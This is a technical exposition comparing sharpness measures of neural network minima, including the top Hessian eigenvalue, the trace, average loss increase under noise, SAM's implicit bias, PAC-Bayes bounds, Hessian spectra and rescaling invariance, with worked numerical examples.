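At a fixed ρ, δL_avg is tiny in large networks because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every steep direction. The ResNet-32 that Shin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD has a trace of 7,290 and roughly 470,000 weights. At ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a δL_avg of 0.00008, while they report 0.00131 with a spread of 0.00103. The reported value is about 17 times the formula's, but the difference is only about 1.2 times the spread, so the two hardly conflict.

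A single draw has two sources of noise. One is the variation in curvature between directions, which in a large network gives a relative standard deviation of √(2/r), where r is the effective rank, just as for Gaussian trace probes. The other is the slope. It cancels in the average but not in any one draw, where it has a standard deviation of ρ‖g‖/√n. Relative to the signal, this is

2‖g‖√n / (ρ tr(H))

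For the ResNet-32, a gradient of length 0.02 makes this ratio about 0.04, which is harmless. A gradient of length 7, which would account for the network's entire δL_grad, makes it about 13. The standard deviation of one draw is then 0.001, close to the reported spread, and reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 17,000 draws. In the two-weight example, a 10% standard error takes 11 draws at the minimum but about 11,000 at (0, 1).

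Pairing each step with its opposite, as in Kim and Lee's symmetric difference, removes the slope noise but requires one extra loss evaluation per draw. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) uses such pairs in training and averages the gradients at the two points. A larger ρ also makes the slope noise smaller relative to the signal, because the signal grows with ρ² and the noise only with ρ.

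Without precautions against noise, an estimate of the average loss increase can come out negative. Shin and colleagues report −0.00062, with a spread of 0.00059, for a ResNet-32 trained with SAM, and −0.000007, with a spread of 0.000028, for a wide residual network (WRN-28-10) trained with SGD. A true average can be negative if the negative eigenvalues outweigh the positive ones, but both networks have positive traces, 2,630 and 660, so noise is the more likely cause. For the wide network, which has about 36.5 million weights, the trace formula gives an increase of 0.00000009. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about that far apart, so the increase would barely change a computed loss near 1. Computing the two losses on different minibatches would add more noise, because the difference between batches can easily exceed such a small increase.

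### What a finite radius adds

The formula ρ² tr(H)/(2n) is accurate only for small steps. The third-order term of the Taylor expansion averages to zero by symmetry, as the first-order term does, so the first correction grows as ρ⁴. For unnormalised noise, Zhang and colleagues bound the error by a constant times σ⁴(n + 4)². The step length, about σ√n, must therefore be small, and a small σ alone is not enough.

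On real networks, higher-order terms often make the average loss increase δL_avg smaller than the quadratic approximation predicts. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, observed that the loss near a minimum grows more slowly than a quadratic, and that several separate scales appear farther out. With this slower growth, doubling the perturbation size ρ multiplies δL_avg by less than four.

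In the extreme case, the loss saturates, meaning that the perturbed network is already so bad that a longer step hardly makes it worse. For example, the loss 1 − exp(−q), where q is the two-weight loss used so far, has the same Hessian at the origin as q but never exceeds 1.

| ρ | Quadratic formula | δL_avg | δL_avg with all curvatures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0149 | 0.0295 |
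| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.307 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.748 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

The average loss increase differs by a factor of two between the two surfaces at ρ = 0.1, but is indistinguishable between them at ρ = 2.

Something similar may have happened in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021). Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and averaged the training loss over 1,000 draws of Gaussian noise added to the weights.

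| Network | λmax | Training loss | Loss under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 180 | 0.86 | 2.39 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 739 | 0.65 | 6.66 |
| ViT-B/16 without softmax in its attention | 1,236 | 0.56 | 7.01 |
| Mixer-B/16 (no attention layers) | 1,644 | 0.45 | 7.78 |

A network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of ln 1000, or 6.91, so the noise left the last three networks about as bad as guessing, or worse. From the ViT to the Mixer, λmax more than doubles, while the average loss increase grows only from 6.0 to 7.3. Saturation of the loss would produce this pattern, although the average increase need not be proportional to λmax in any case.

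Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a finite step can raise the loss far more than the quadratic formula predicts. For the ResNet-32 that Shin and colleagues trained with Shampoo, the formula gives an average increase of 0.07, but the reported δL_avg is about 49,000, with an even larger spread.

Long steps can also reveal features of the loss surface that no derivative at w could show. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to language models and recorded their benchmark scores. The scores stayed flat over a wide range of step lengths and then collapsed, and the curves were nearly identical for different random directions. For Qwen2.5-7B on a safety benchmark, a statistical test showed with 99% confidence that noise with σ = 0.01 left the score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. With 7 billion weights,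 that noise is a step of length about 840. Along the worst direction they found by gradient ascent, the scores collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. The flat range appears mainly when each answer is scored as right or wrong, whereas measures based on the probabilities of the answers gave smooth curves.

### Finite-scale trace and finite-scale top eigenvalue

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, turn loss increases at a chosen noise level σ into counterparts of the trace and λmax:

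tr_fs(σ) = E[L(w + σ|w|⊙z) − L(w)] / σ²

λ_fs(σ) = max over v of [L(w + σ|w|⊙v) + L(w − σ|w|⊙v) − 2L(w)] / σ²

Here z is Gaussian and unnormalised, v has length 1, and |w|⊙ multiplies each entry by the absolute value of the corresponding weight, so that large weights move more. As σ shrinks, tr_fs approaches half the trace of the Hessian rescaled by these absolute values, and λ_fs approaches the top eigenvalue of the same rescaled Hessian. The factor of one half doesn't affect rankings, but it matters when comparing tr_fs directly with a Hutchinson estimate. Estimating tr_fs needs only random draws. To estimate λ_fs, Cheng and colleagues improve several starting directions by gradient ascent and keep the largest value, which can be below the true maximum.

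The two-weight example omits the weight scaling because both weights are zero at the minimum. Its loss is exactly quadratic, so tr_fs is 3 and λ_fs is 4.41 at every σ. On the saturating version with σ = 1, they drop to 0.73 and 1.78. The difference from the small-σ values shows how far the surface departs from a quadratic.

At the same σ, the step in tr_fs is about σ‖w‖ long, while the step in λ_fs is at most σ times the largest single weight. Cheng and colleagues go up to σ = 0.5, where tr_fs changes a typical weight by about half its size. In most of their settings, the measures at such large scales explained generalisation better than the infinitesimal measures.

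### Why PAC-Bayes bounds use the average

PAC-Bayes theory is one reason for the interest in average sharpness. It bounds the average test loss of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution. This distribution, the posterior, may depend on the training data, while a second distribution, the prior, must be fixed before seeing the data. With high probability, the average test loss under the posterior is at most the average training loss under it plus a penalty for how far the posterior is from the prior.

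Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, choose Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around zero as the prior, and the same noise around the trained weights w as the posterior. Adding and subtracting the training loss L(w) then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and m training examples,

average test loss ≤ L(w) + (E[L(w + σz)] − L(w)) + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m)

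The middle term of the bound is the unnormalised average loss increase. It is an average because the bound concerns randomly drawn weights, and the argument does not involve a worst direction. Wen and colleagues point out that the bound that motivated SAM also rests on average sharpness, and that the worst-case version is only a looser upper bound.

Because of the last term, low sharpness alone guarantees nothing. As σ shrinks, the middle term goes to zero but the last one grows, so the noise can't be made arbitrarily small. With the ResNet-32's trace of 7,290, 50,000 training examples and an assumed weight norm of 40, the sum of the two terms is smallest near σ = 0.04, where it is about 18. Bounds of this type usually assume a loss between 0 and 1, so a value of 18 guarantees nothing. The theory gives a reason to measure average sharpness together with the size of the weights, but it doesn't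 give a usable prediction for such a network.

Neyshabur and colleagues plotted expected sharpness against the weight-norm term over a range of perturbation scales σ instead of adding the two. Image networks trained on random labels, which cannot generalise, needed larger norms than networks trained on true labels to reach the same expected sharpness of 0.05.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) replaces the average loss increase with the Hessian trace. This replacement requires an extra term for how much the noise changes the Hessian. In the paper's experiments, this change was small compared with the theoretical limit on it.

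SAM can end up minimising the average loss increase. Wen and colleagues proved that, with small learning rates and radii, SAM on the full dataset moves towards minima with a low λmax, while SAM on one example at a time moves towards minima with a low trace. The Hessian of a single example can have only one nonzero eigenvalue, which then equals its trace, so lowering each example's top eigenvalue lowers the trace of the full Hessian.

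## When the four measures rank two networks differently

The four measures give different weights to the directions of the loss surface, so they can put the same two networks in opposite orders. At a minimum, though, λmax and the trace cannot diverge without limit. No eigenvalue is negative there, so the trace is at least as large as its largest term, λmax. If k eigenvalues are non-zero (k is the rank of the Hessian), the trace is also at most k times λmax:

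λmax ≤ tr H ≤ k λmax

In the two-weight example, these three numbers are 4.41, 6 and 8.83. The trace equals λmax if the loss curves in only one direction, and k λmax if it curves equally in k directions.

If one network's λmax is ten times another's, the second network can have the larger trace only if its ratio of trace to λmax is more than ten times the first's. For the ResNet-32 that Shin and colleagues trained with SGD, the trace is 7,290 and λmax is 265, a ratio of 27.5. If that network's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the loss curves in at least 28 directions. The effective rank r is then at least 27.5, because tr(H²) is at most λmax times the trace, and ten Gaussian probes estimate the trace with a standard deviation of at most 8.5%.

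The first inequality can fail when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the loss ½(x₁² − x₂²), whose Hessian has a λmax of 1 and a trace of 0 everywhere. Omae and colleagues therefore accept the trace as an indicator of sharpness only where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive.

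When the step ρ is small and the weights are very near a minimum, the other two measures depend on the same eigenvalues. The average loss increase is about ρ² tr(H)/(2n), so it ranks networks of equal size in the same order as the trace. The gradient is H times the displacement from the minimum, so it has no component along flat directions, and the curvature along the gradient lies between the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and λmax.

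### Two networks with 1,000 weights

Network A has one Hessian eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. Network B has 100 eigenvalues of 10, and the other 900 are zero. Both networks are at a minimum or close enough that the gradient is negligible, and ρ is 0.1.

| Measure | A | B | Sharper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| λmax | 100 | 10 | A, by a factor of 10 |
| Trace | 110 | 1,000 | B, by a factor of 9.1 |
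| δL_avg | 0.00055 | 0.005 | B, by a factor of 9.1 |
| δL_grad | 0.00005 to 0.5 | 0.05 | depends on the gradient |

Each row applies to a different kind of step. The most harmful step of length 0.1 raises A's loss by 0.5 and B's by 0.05. A random step of the same length almost always has very little component along A's one steep direction, but always has some along B's hundred steep directions.

In B, all the non-zero eigenvalues are 10, so the curvature along the gradient is 10 wherever the gradient points. In A, this curvature depends on the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the steep eigenvector. A is sharper by δL_grad if that share is above 10%, and B is sharper if it is below.

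The learning rate can determine which network has the higher gradient-direction sharpness. Suppose A's weights start equally far from the minimum along every eigenvector. Nearly all of the gradient is then along the steep eigenvector, and A is ten times sharper than B by this measure. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 removes the steep displacement completely, because 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. The curvature along A's remaining gradient is 0.01, so B is now 1,000 times sharper. With a learning rate of 0.0199, just under A's stability limit of 0.02, the steep displacement shrinks by only 1% per step, and B becomes sharper after about 700 steps.

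A nonzero gradient at the end of training can also change the ranking. At this radius, a gradient of length 0.5 adds 0.05 to δL_grad, the same amount as B's curvature does.

### Hessian spectra of trained networks

Real spectra combine features of A and B. According to *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019), Sagun and colleagues found that the spectra of small classifiers have a continuous bulk of eigenvalues and C isolated outliers, where C is the number of classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern on full-size image networks and several datasets. Published plots sometimes also show a second, smaller bulk beyond the main one, as *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) notes.

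The outliers and the bulk have different origins. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, is the Hessian the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. The other matrix contains the curvature of the outputs. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* found outliers only in the Gauss–Newton matrix, where they come from a component of rank C, and attributed most of the bulk to the other matrix. λmax therefore depends mainly on how the outputs for whole classes respond to the weights, while the trace also includes the bulk.

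The bulk's share of the trace depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) fitted the ordered eigenvalues of trained networks with a power law, in which the i-th largest is proportional to 1/iˢ, and found s close to 1. If a million eigenvalues followed this law with s = 1, the trace would be 14.4 times λmax and the top ten eigenvalues would supply 20% of it. With s = 0.65, the trace would be about 360 times λmax and the top ten would supply about 1%. The trace and λmax can rank two networks in opposite orders only if their spectra have different shapes, because networks of the same size and with the same s would have the same ratio of trace to λmax.

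The most detailed spectra of a language model come from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights, excluding embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens. They then ran 1,200 Lanczos iterations on each checkpoint, which resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. The Lanczos vectors for one checkpoint took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs.

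With small and medium training batches, the spectrum had a head of about 8,000 large eigenvalues, close to the model's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. This matches the earlier pattern, since a language model chooses among tokens as a classifier chooses among classes. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the layer that turns the model's internal state into token scores. With batches of 1,024 sequences the head disappeared, which the paper attributes to Adam's rescaling cancelling it. The remaining eigenvalues, the tail, followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the full Hessian. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each. Neither the batch size nor Adam's rescaling changed the shape of the tail.

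In such a model, λmax describes one direction, usually in the output layer, while the tail contains contributions from every layer. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which lower the trace. After Adam's rescaling, the largest of these were as big in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much bigger at 1,024. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that are almost never active. Adam's divisors for their weights shrink towards zero, which inflates any curvature along those weights.

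They also measured how the gradient is distributed over the eigenvectors, with both rescaled as in Adam. For a quadratic loss, the removable loss along eigenvector i is cᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where cᵢ is the gradient's component along that eigenvector and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. In the tail of the Gauss–Newton matrix's spectrum, this quantity fell only as i to the power −0.1 to −0.2, so millions of low-curvature directions together held most of the removable loss in the part of the spectrum that the measurements could resolve. The squared component cᵢ² is the removable loss times 2λᵢ, so it falls faster with i. The curvature along the gradient multiplies cᵢ² by another factor of λᵢ. The curvature term of δL_grad is therefore weighted towards high-curvature directions, even when most of the remaining loss lies elsewhere.

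Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, ran Lanczos iteration on open models with up to 100 billion weights, using differences between two gradients in place of exact Hessian-vector products. They found that approximating the Hessian by separate blocks along its diagonal, a common shortcut, can give errors as large as the quantities themselves. The shortcut preserves the trace, because the blocks keep every diagonal entry, but it can change λmax, which also depends on the entries between blocks. In the two-weight example, treating each weight as its own block keeps the trace at 6 but lowers λmax from 4.41 to 4.

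### What λmax and the trace leave out

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that neither λmax nor the trace describes enough of the spectrum to predict generalisation. They divide the eigenvalues into a few large ones, many middling ones that matter together, and a mass near zero that matters little. They say λmax captures only the large eigenvalues and the trace only the middling ones. The claim about λmax is true by definition. The claim about the trace holds only if the middling eigenvalues have the larger sum, so it fails for network A, where a single eigenvalue supplies 91% of the trace. A fairer objection is that the trace does not show how the curvature is spread across the eigenvalues.

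Their alternative measures how unevenly the curvature is distributed. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results add up to 1 like probabilities, and compute the Rényi entropy

H_α = ln(Σᵢ (λᵢ / tr H)^α) / (1 − α)

Rényi sharpness is −H_α, usually computed for one layer at a time. It is highest when one direction has all the curvature. Orders α below 1 give small eigenvalues more influence, and orders above 1 give large ones more. The layers of a ResNet-18 had spectra of two shapes. The recommended order is α = 0.5 for layers with a distinct group of medium-sized eigenvalues, and α = 1.5 for layers with only a few large eigenvalues and the rest near zero. The order whose sharpness correlated best with generalisation matched this recommendation in 1,451 of 1,630 cases.

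Across ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, the whole network's Rényi sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with −0.05 for the Hessian trace. This comparison somewhat favours Rényi sharpness, because the reported result uses the α with the highest correlation, while the trace has no parameter to tune.

Rényi sharpness does not measure how fast the loss rises. If every Hessian eigenvalue is multiplied by 100, a small step from a minimum raises the loss 100 times as much, but the entropy stays the same. Two networks can therefore have the same Rényi sharpness and very different values of all four standard measures.

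### A general family of Hessian measures

Tahmasebi and colleagues place λmax, the trace and many other measures in one family:

S = φ(∫ ψ(½vᵀHv) dμ(v))

Here μ determines which directions v are used and how much weight each gets. The function ψ transforms half the curvature along v, the integral averages the results, and φ transforms the average. With μ uniform over directions of length 1 and no transformations, S is tr(H)/(2n). Replacing the average with twice the maximum over the same directions gives λmax.

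If v is Gaussian, twice the variance of ½vᵀHv is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is its squared Frobenius norm. This variance also makes Gaussian trace probes noisy, so the scatter between probes is itself a measure of sharpness. Positive and negative curvature can cancel in the trace but not in this measure. Another choice of the three ingredients gives the determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues.

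Applied to networks A and B, these measures produce almost any verdict:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared eigenvalues | 10,000.1 | 10,000 |
| Product of non-zero eigenvalues | 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁶ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Rényi sharpness, α = 0.5 | −4.70 | −4.61 |
| Rényi sharpness, α = 1.5 | −0.28 | −4.61 |

The sum of squared eigenvalues is nearly the same for both networks. The product of the nonzero eigenvalues ranks B as sharper, mainly because it includes A's 999 tiny eigenvalues but omits B's 900 zeros. The two Rényi orders rank the networks in opposite orders, although the gap at α = 0.5 is small.

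Tahmasebi and colleagues proved that the family can represent any continuous function of the Hessian's eigenvalues, if the eigenvalues stay within a bounded range, by combining at most n such averages for a network with n weights. Representing any continuous function of the whole Hessian, including its eigenvectors, takes at most n(n + 1)/2 averages, or 500,500 for a network with 1,000 weights. The theorem shows that many measures are possible but gives no reason to prefer one.

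Their experiments didn't show which measure is best either. They used three measures from the family as training penalties and compared them with SAM on a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, SAM reached 95.54% test accuracy, compared with 95.10% for the determinant penalty, 95.04% for the trace and 94.96% for the Frobenius norm. When they corrupted 20% of the training labels, the Frobenius norm penalty did best with 87.57%, followed by the trace with 87.20%, SAM with 85.42% and the determinant with 83.61%.

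### Which minimum each loss favours

The disagreements also matter for training, because an optimiser that minimises one kind of sharpness may raise another. Wen and colleagues analysed three losses, each evaluated after moving the network's weights by a step of length ρ. The worst-direction loss uses the step that raises the loss most. The ascent-direction loss uses a step along the gradient, which is SAM's approximation to that worst step. The average-direction loss averages over random steps.

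The theory of Wen and colleagues assumes that the loss is smooth and that its minimisers form a continuous surface (a manifold) on which the Hessian has the same rank everywhere. On a manifold, even a slight bias can make the weights drift a long way, whereas a small ρ could not move them from one isolated minimum to another. Wen and colleagues justify the manifold assumption by citing earlier findings that paths of low loss connect the minima of neural networks.

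As ρ shrinks to zero, the three losses favour different points on the manifold:

- The worst-direction loss favours the minimum with the smallest λmax.
- The ascent-direction loss favours the minimum with the lowest smallest non-zero eigenvalue.
- The average-direction loss favours the minimum with the smallest trace.

The worst-direction and average-direction results follow from the loss increases at a minimum, which are ½ρ²λmax and ρ² tr(H)/(2n) respectively. The ascent-direction loss is undefined at a minimum, so it can only be minimised by approaching one. The increase is smallest when the approach is along the eigenvector with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, where it tends to ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The larger eigenvalues then do not affect the loss. By this criterion, a minimum with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1 is better than one with eigenvalues 3 and 2.

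These preferences are weak because the three rises are all proportional to ρ², so they influence the outcome only if the optimiser gets within about ρ² of the lowest possible value. A less exact solution can lie anywhere on the manifold.

### Why full-batch SAM still lowers λmax

SAM approximates the gradient of the ascent-direction loss by taking the ordinary gradient at the perturbed weights, without accounting for how the perturbation changes with the weights. Wen and colleagues proved that this second approximation undoes the effect of the first, so SAM on the full dataset lowers λmax after all.

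The reason is that SAM turns the gradient towards the top eigenvector. On a quadratic loss with Hessian H, one SAM update multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖g‖

where η is the learning rate. The last term grows as the gradient shrinks, and it grows fastest for steep directions. In the two-weight example with η = ρ = 0.1, the weights settle into jumping back and forth along the steep eigenvector, 0.028 to either side of the minimum. There the factor is −1 for the steep direction and 0.64 for the shallow one, so the shallow displacement dies out while the steep one persists. The gradient then points along the top eigenvector.

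On a real loss surface, the curvature varies along the manifold. The slope and the Hessian contribute almost nothing to the gradient at the perturbed point in directions along the manifold, since the loss is flat there. The remaining gradient along the manifold is ½ρ² times the rate at which the curvature in the perturbation direction changes. The perturbation now points along the top eigenvector, so each update moves the weights slightly towards lower λmax.

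In the proof, SAM first follows ordinary gradient descent to the manifold, then moves along it for about 1/(ηρ²) steps, or 4,000 steps with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. The proof requires λmax to be strictly larger than the second eigenvalue. It also requires a small learning rate and a perturbation radius that is small even compared with the learning rate, which is far from SAM's usual settings.

### Batch size one and a four-weight example

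If a network has a single output and fits every example exactly, each example's Hessian at the minimum has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and that example's gradient lies along the corresponding eigenvector. When SAM uses one example per update, each update therefore lowers the trace of that example's Hessian, and over many updates SAM lowers the trace of the full Hessian. This proof does not cover cross-entropy classifiers, because they have several outputs and their loss never quite reaches its minimum.

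The argument doesn't extend to batch sizes in between. The proofs rely on the displacement lining up with the batch's steepest direction, and no displacement can line up with two batches whose steepest directions differ. Wen and colleagues leave these batch sizes, the ones used in practice, as an open problem.

They illustrate the three outcomes with a loss of four weights:

L = F₁x₃² + F₂x₄², with F₁ = x₁² + 6x₂² + 8 and F₂ = 4(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + 1

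Every point with x₃ = x₄ = 0 is a minimum with zero loss, whatever x₁ and x₂ are. The Hessian at such a point has two non-zero eigenvalues, 2F₁ and 2F₂. Full-batch SAM, SAM on one term of the loss at a time, and gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss all quickly reached zero loss, then drifted along the manifold of minima to different points.

| Method | End point (x₁, x₂) | λmax | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Trace |
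|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch SAM | (0, 0) | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| SAM, one term at a time | (4/5, 1/7) | 17.5 | 3.8 | 21.3 |
| Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss | (1, 1) | 30 | 2 | 32 |

Full-batch SAM's solution has a 9% lower λmax but a 31% higher trace than the solution found by SAM on single terms, so neither is flatter by both measures. Gradient descent on the ascent-direction loss reached the sharpest of the three solutions by both λmax and the trace, but that solution has the smallest loss increase along its gradient.

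## Rescaled weights and other reasons a reading changes

Two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. Their test accuracy is then identical, but all four sharpness measures can differ. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised this objection to sharpness measures in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It matters when comparing optimisers, because different optimisers produce weights of different sizes.

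### One function, two readings

Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, a and then b. With a single training example, whose input and target are both 1, the squared-error loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The output depends only on the product ab, so the points a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function, and both have zero loss. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian is [[b², 1], [1, a²]]. Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, a² + b².

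| Measure, with ρ = 0.1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λmax | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| δL_grad, very near the minimum | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| δL_avg | 0.005 | 0.25 |

All four measures grow by a factor of 50. The gradient, (ab − 1)(b, a), lies along the top Hessian eigenvector, so δL_grad measures the loss increase in the sharpest direction for both networks. The gradient's length is |ab − 1| √(a² + b²), so if training stops at the same small error in ab, the remaining gradient is also about seven times longer in the second network.

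For this loss, (1, 1) is the flattest pair of weights that gives the same function, and other pairs can be arbitrarily sharp. With more than two weights multiplied together, λmax at a product of 1 is the sum of 1/xᵢ² over the weights xᵢ, which grows without limit as any weight approaches zero. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves more generally that, in networks without activation functions, λmax at a minimum can be arbitrarily high if one layer's matrix is small enough.

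### The objection in real networks

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. If you multiply the weights going into a hidden layer by α and the weights coming out by 1/α, the network computes the same function, but its Hessian changes from H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for the incoming weights and α for the outgoing weights.

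From this formula, Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any chosen number, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose λmax exceeds it. The trace is at least λmax at a minimum, so it can also grow without limit. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once. Shrinking one layer until its weights have length ρ inflates the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ just as easily, because a single step can then set the whole layer to zero. In the example, a step of 0.1 takes b from 0.1 to 0 and raises the loss to 0.5.

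The volume measure of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber has the opposite problem. It makes all minima of a ReLU network with one hidden layer equally flat, because the connected region of nearly constant error around each one has infinite volume. In the example, the strip where ab is within 0.01 of 1 has a width of 0.02/a, so its area up to a = A grows as 0.02 ln A, without limit.

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that each hidden neuron can be rescaled separately without changing the function. Reordering the neurons also leaves the function unchanged, but it doesn't affect the sharpness measures because it only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian.

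The proofs show that sharp copies of good solutions exist, but not that training finds them, so the practical question is how much weight sizes differ between the networks being compared.

### Why optimisers trigger the problem

Suppose training on the two-weight product starts at a = 2, b = 0.1. Gradient descent with very small steps changes a and b at rates proportional to b and a respectively, which keeps a² − b² constant. It ends near (2.06, 0.49), where λmax is 4.46. An idealised version of Adam rescales the gradient so that both weights move equally far in every step, which keeps a − b constant. It ends near (2.33, 0.43), where λmax is 5.61. Adam's λmax is 26% higher, although both runs learned the same function.

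Weight decay also changes the reading. In the two-weight product it pulls the weights along the valley towards (1, 1) and lowers the curvature. In layers with normalisation it does the reverse. Batch normalisation, for example, standardises each channel's values over the batch, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive number c changes nothing:

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides once with respect to w gives g(cw) = g(w)/c, and differentiating twice gives

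H(cw) = H(w)/c²

If weight decay halves the weights of a scale-invariant layer, the curvature with respect to them quadruples while the function stays the same. Larger weights always give a lower reading, so these layers have no flattest version. Dinh and colleagues reached the same conclusion for weight normalisation, which represents each weight vector as a length times a direction.

Two optimisers with different weight decay can therefore get different readings from normalisation alone, and the sign of the effect depends on the architecture.

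### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, answered the objection by letting large weights move further than small ones. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all steps ε for which

‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where the division is entry by entry. With ρ = 0.1, the limit on either weight at (1, 1) is 0.1. At (10, 0.1), the limit is 1 for a and 0.01 for b.

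To prove invariance, suppose that multiplying the weights w by a diagonal matrix A of scale factors leaves the function unchanged. Replacing w with Aw turns every allowed step ε into an allowed step Aε, and L(Aw + Aε) equals L(w + ε), so the largest rise in loss is the same.

For small radii, adaptive sharpness reduces to the curvature of a rescaled Hessian, diag(|w|) H diag(|w|), whose entry in row i and column j is |wᵢ||wⱼ|Hᵢⱼ. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, at a minimum of the loss, the worst-case version approaches ½ρ² times the rescaled Hessian's top eigenvalue, and the average version approaches ½ρ² times its trace. In the example, the rescaled Hessian is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at both points, so its top eigenvalue and trace are both 2.

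Under the new limit, the step that raises the loss most to first order is ρ|w|²g divided by the length of |w|g, with squares and products again taken entry by entry. Using this step in δL_grad removes the effect of rescaling from that measure as well.

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the scalings that occur in common architectures. In residual networks, a convolution before batch normalisation can be rescaled, and the normalisation layer's weights can be scaled up while the next convolution is scaled down by the same factor. In vision transformers, the scalings include the same kind of exchange between the query and key matrices of attention. None of these scalings changes adaptive sharpness, although one of them only approximately preserves the function in transformers with the GELU activation.

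Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's size for numerical stability, which makes the invariance slightly inexact. They also argue that biases should be perturbed without rescaling, because shifting a network's biases sometimes leaves its function unchanged.

Their experiments suggest that the correction matters most for weight decay. They varied one training setting at a time and computed the rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, between sharpness and generalisation gap. When weight decay varied, the correlation was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. When the learning rate varied, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.563 and 0.577. This pattern would arise if stronger weight decay shrinks the weights in normalised layers, because smaller weights there raise ordinary sharpness.

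### What the scaling leaves in

Rescaling is one of the ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Cheng and colleagues compute the trace and top eigenvalue from the rescaled Hessian, and they consider scale invariance desirable but not a guarantee of a sound measure.

Attention layers give the clearest case. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that these layers use certain pairs of weight matrices G and H only through the product GHᵀ (this H is a weight matrix, not the Hessian). Replacing G with GA⁻¹ and H with HAᵀ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the product unchanged, because (GA⁻¹)(HAᵀ)ᵀ = GHᵀ. In a single attention layer with four d × d weight matrices, this freedom makes half of the 4d² dimensions redundant. Rescaling individual weights accounts for only a small part of this redundancy.

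For example, suppose a model with four weights has output g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ and a target of 1. At a minimum, the ordinary λmax is the sum of the four squared weights, and the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is 2(g₁²h₁² + g₂²h₂²).

| Weights | Output | λmax | Rescaled λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = (1, 0), h = (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| g = h = (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| g = (5, 4), h = (1, −1) | 1 | 43 | 82 |

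Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees, as in the second row, halves the rescaled λmax but doesn't change the ordinary one, so the correction can introduce a difference where there was none.

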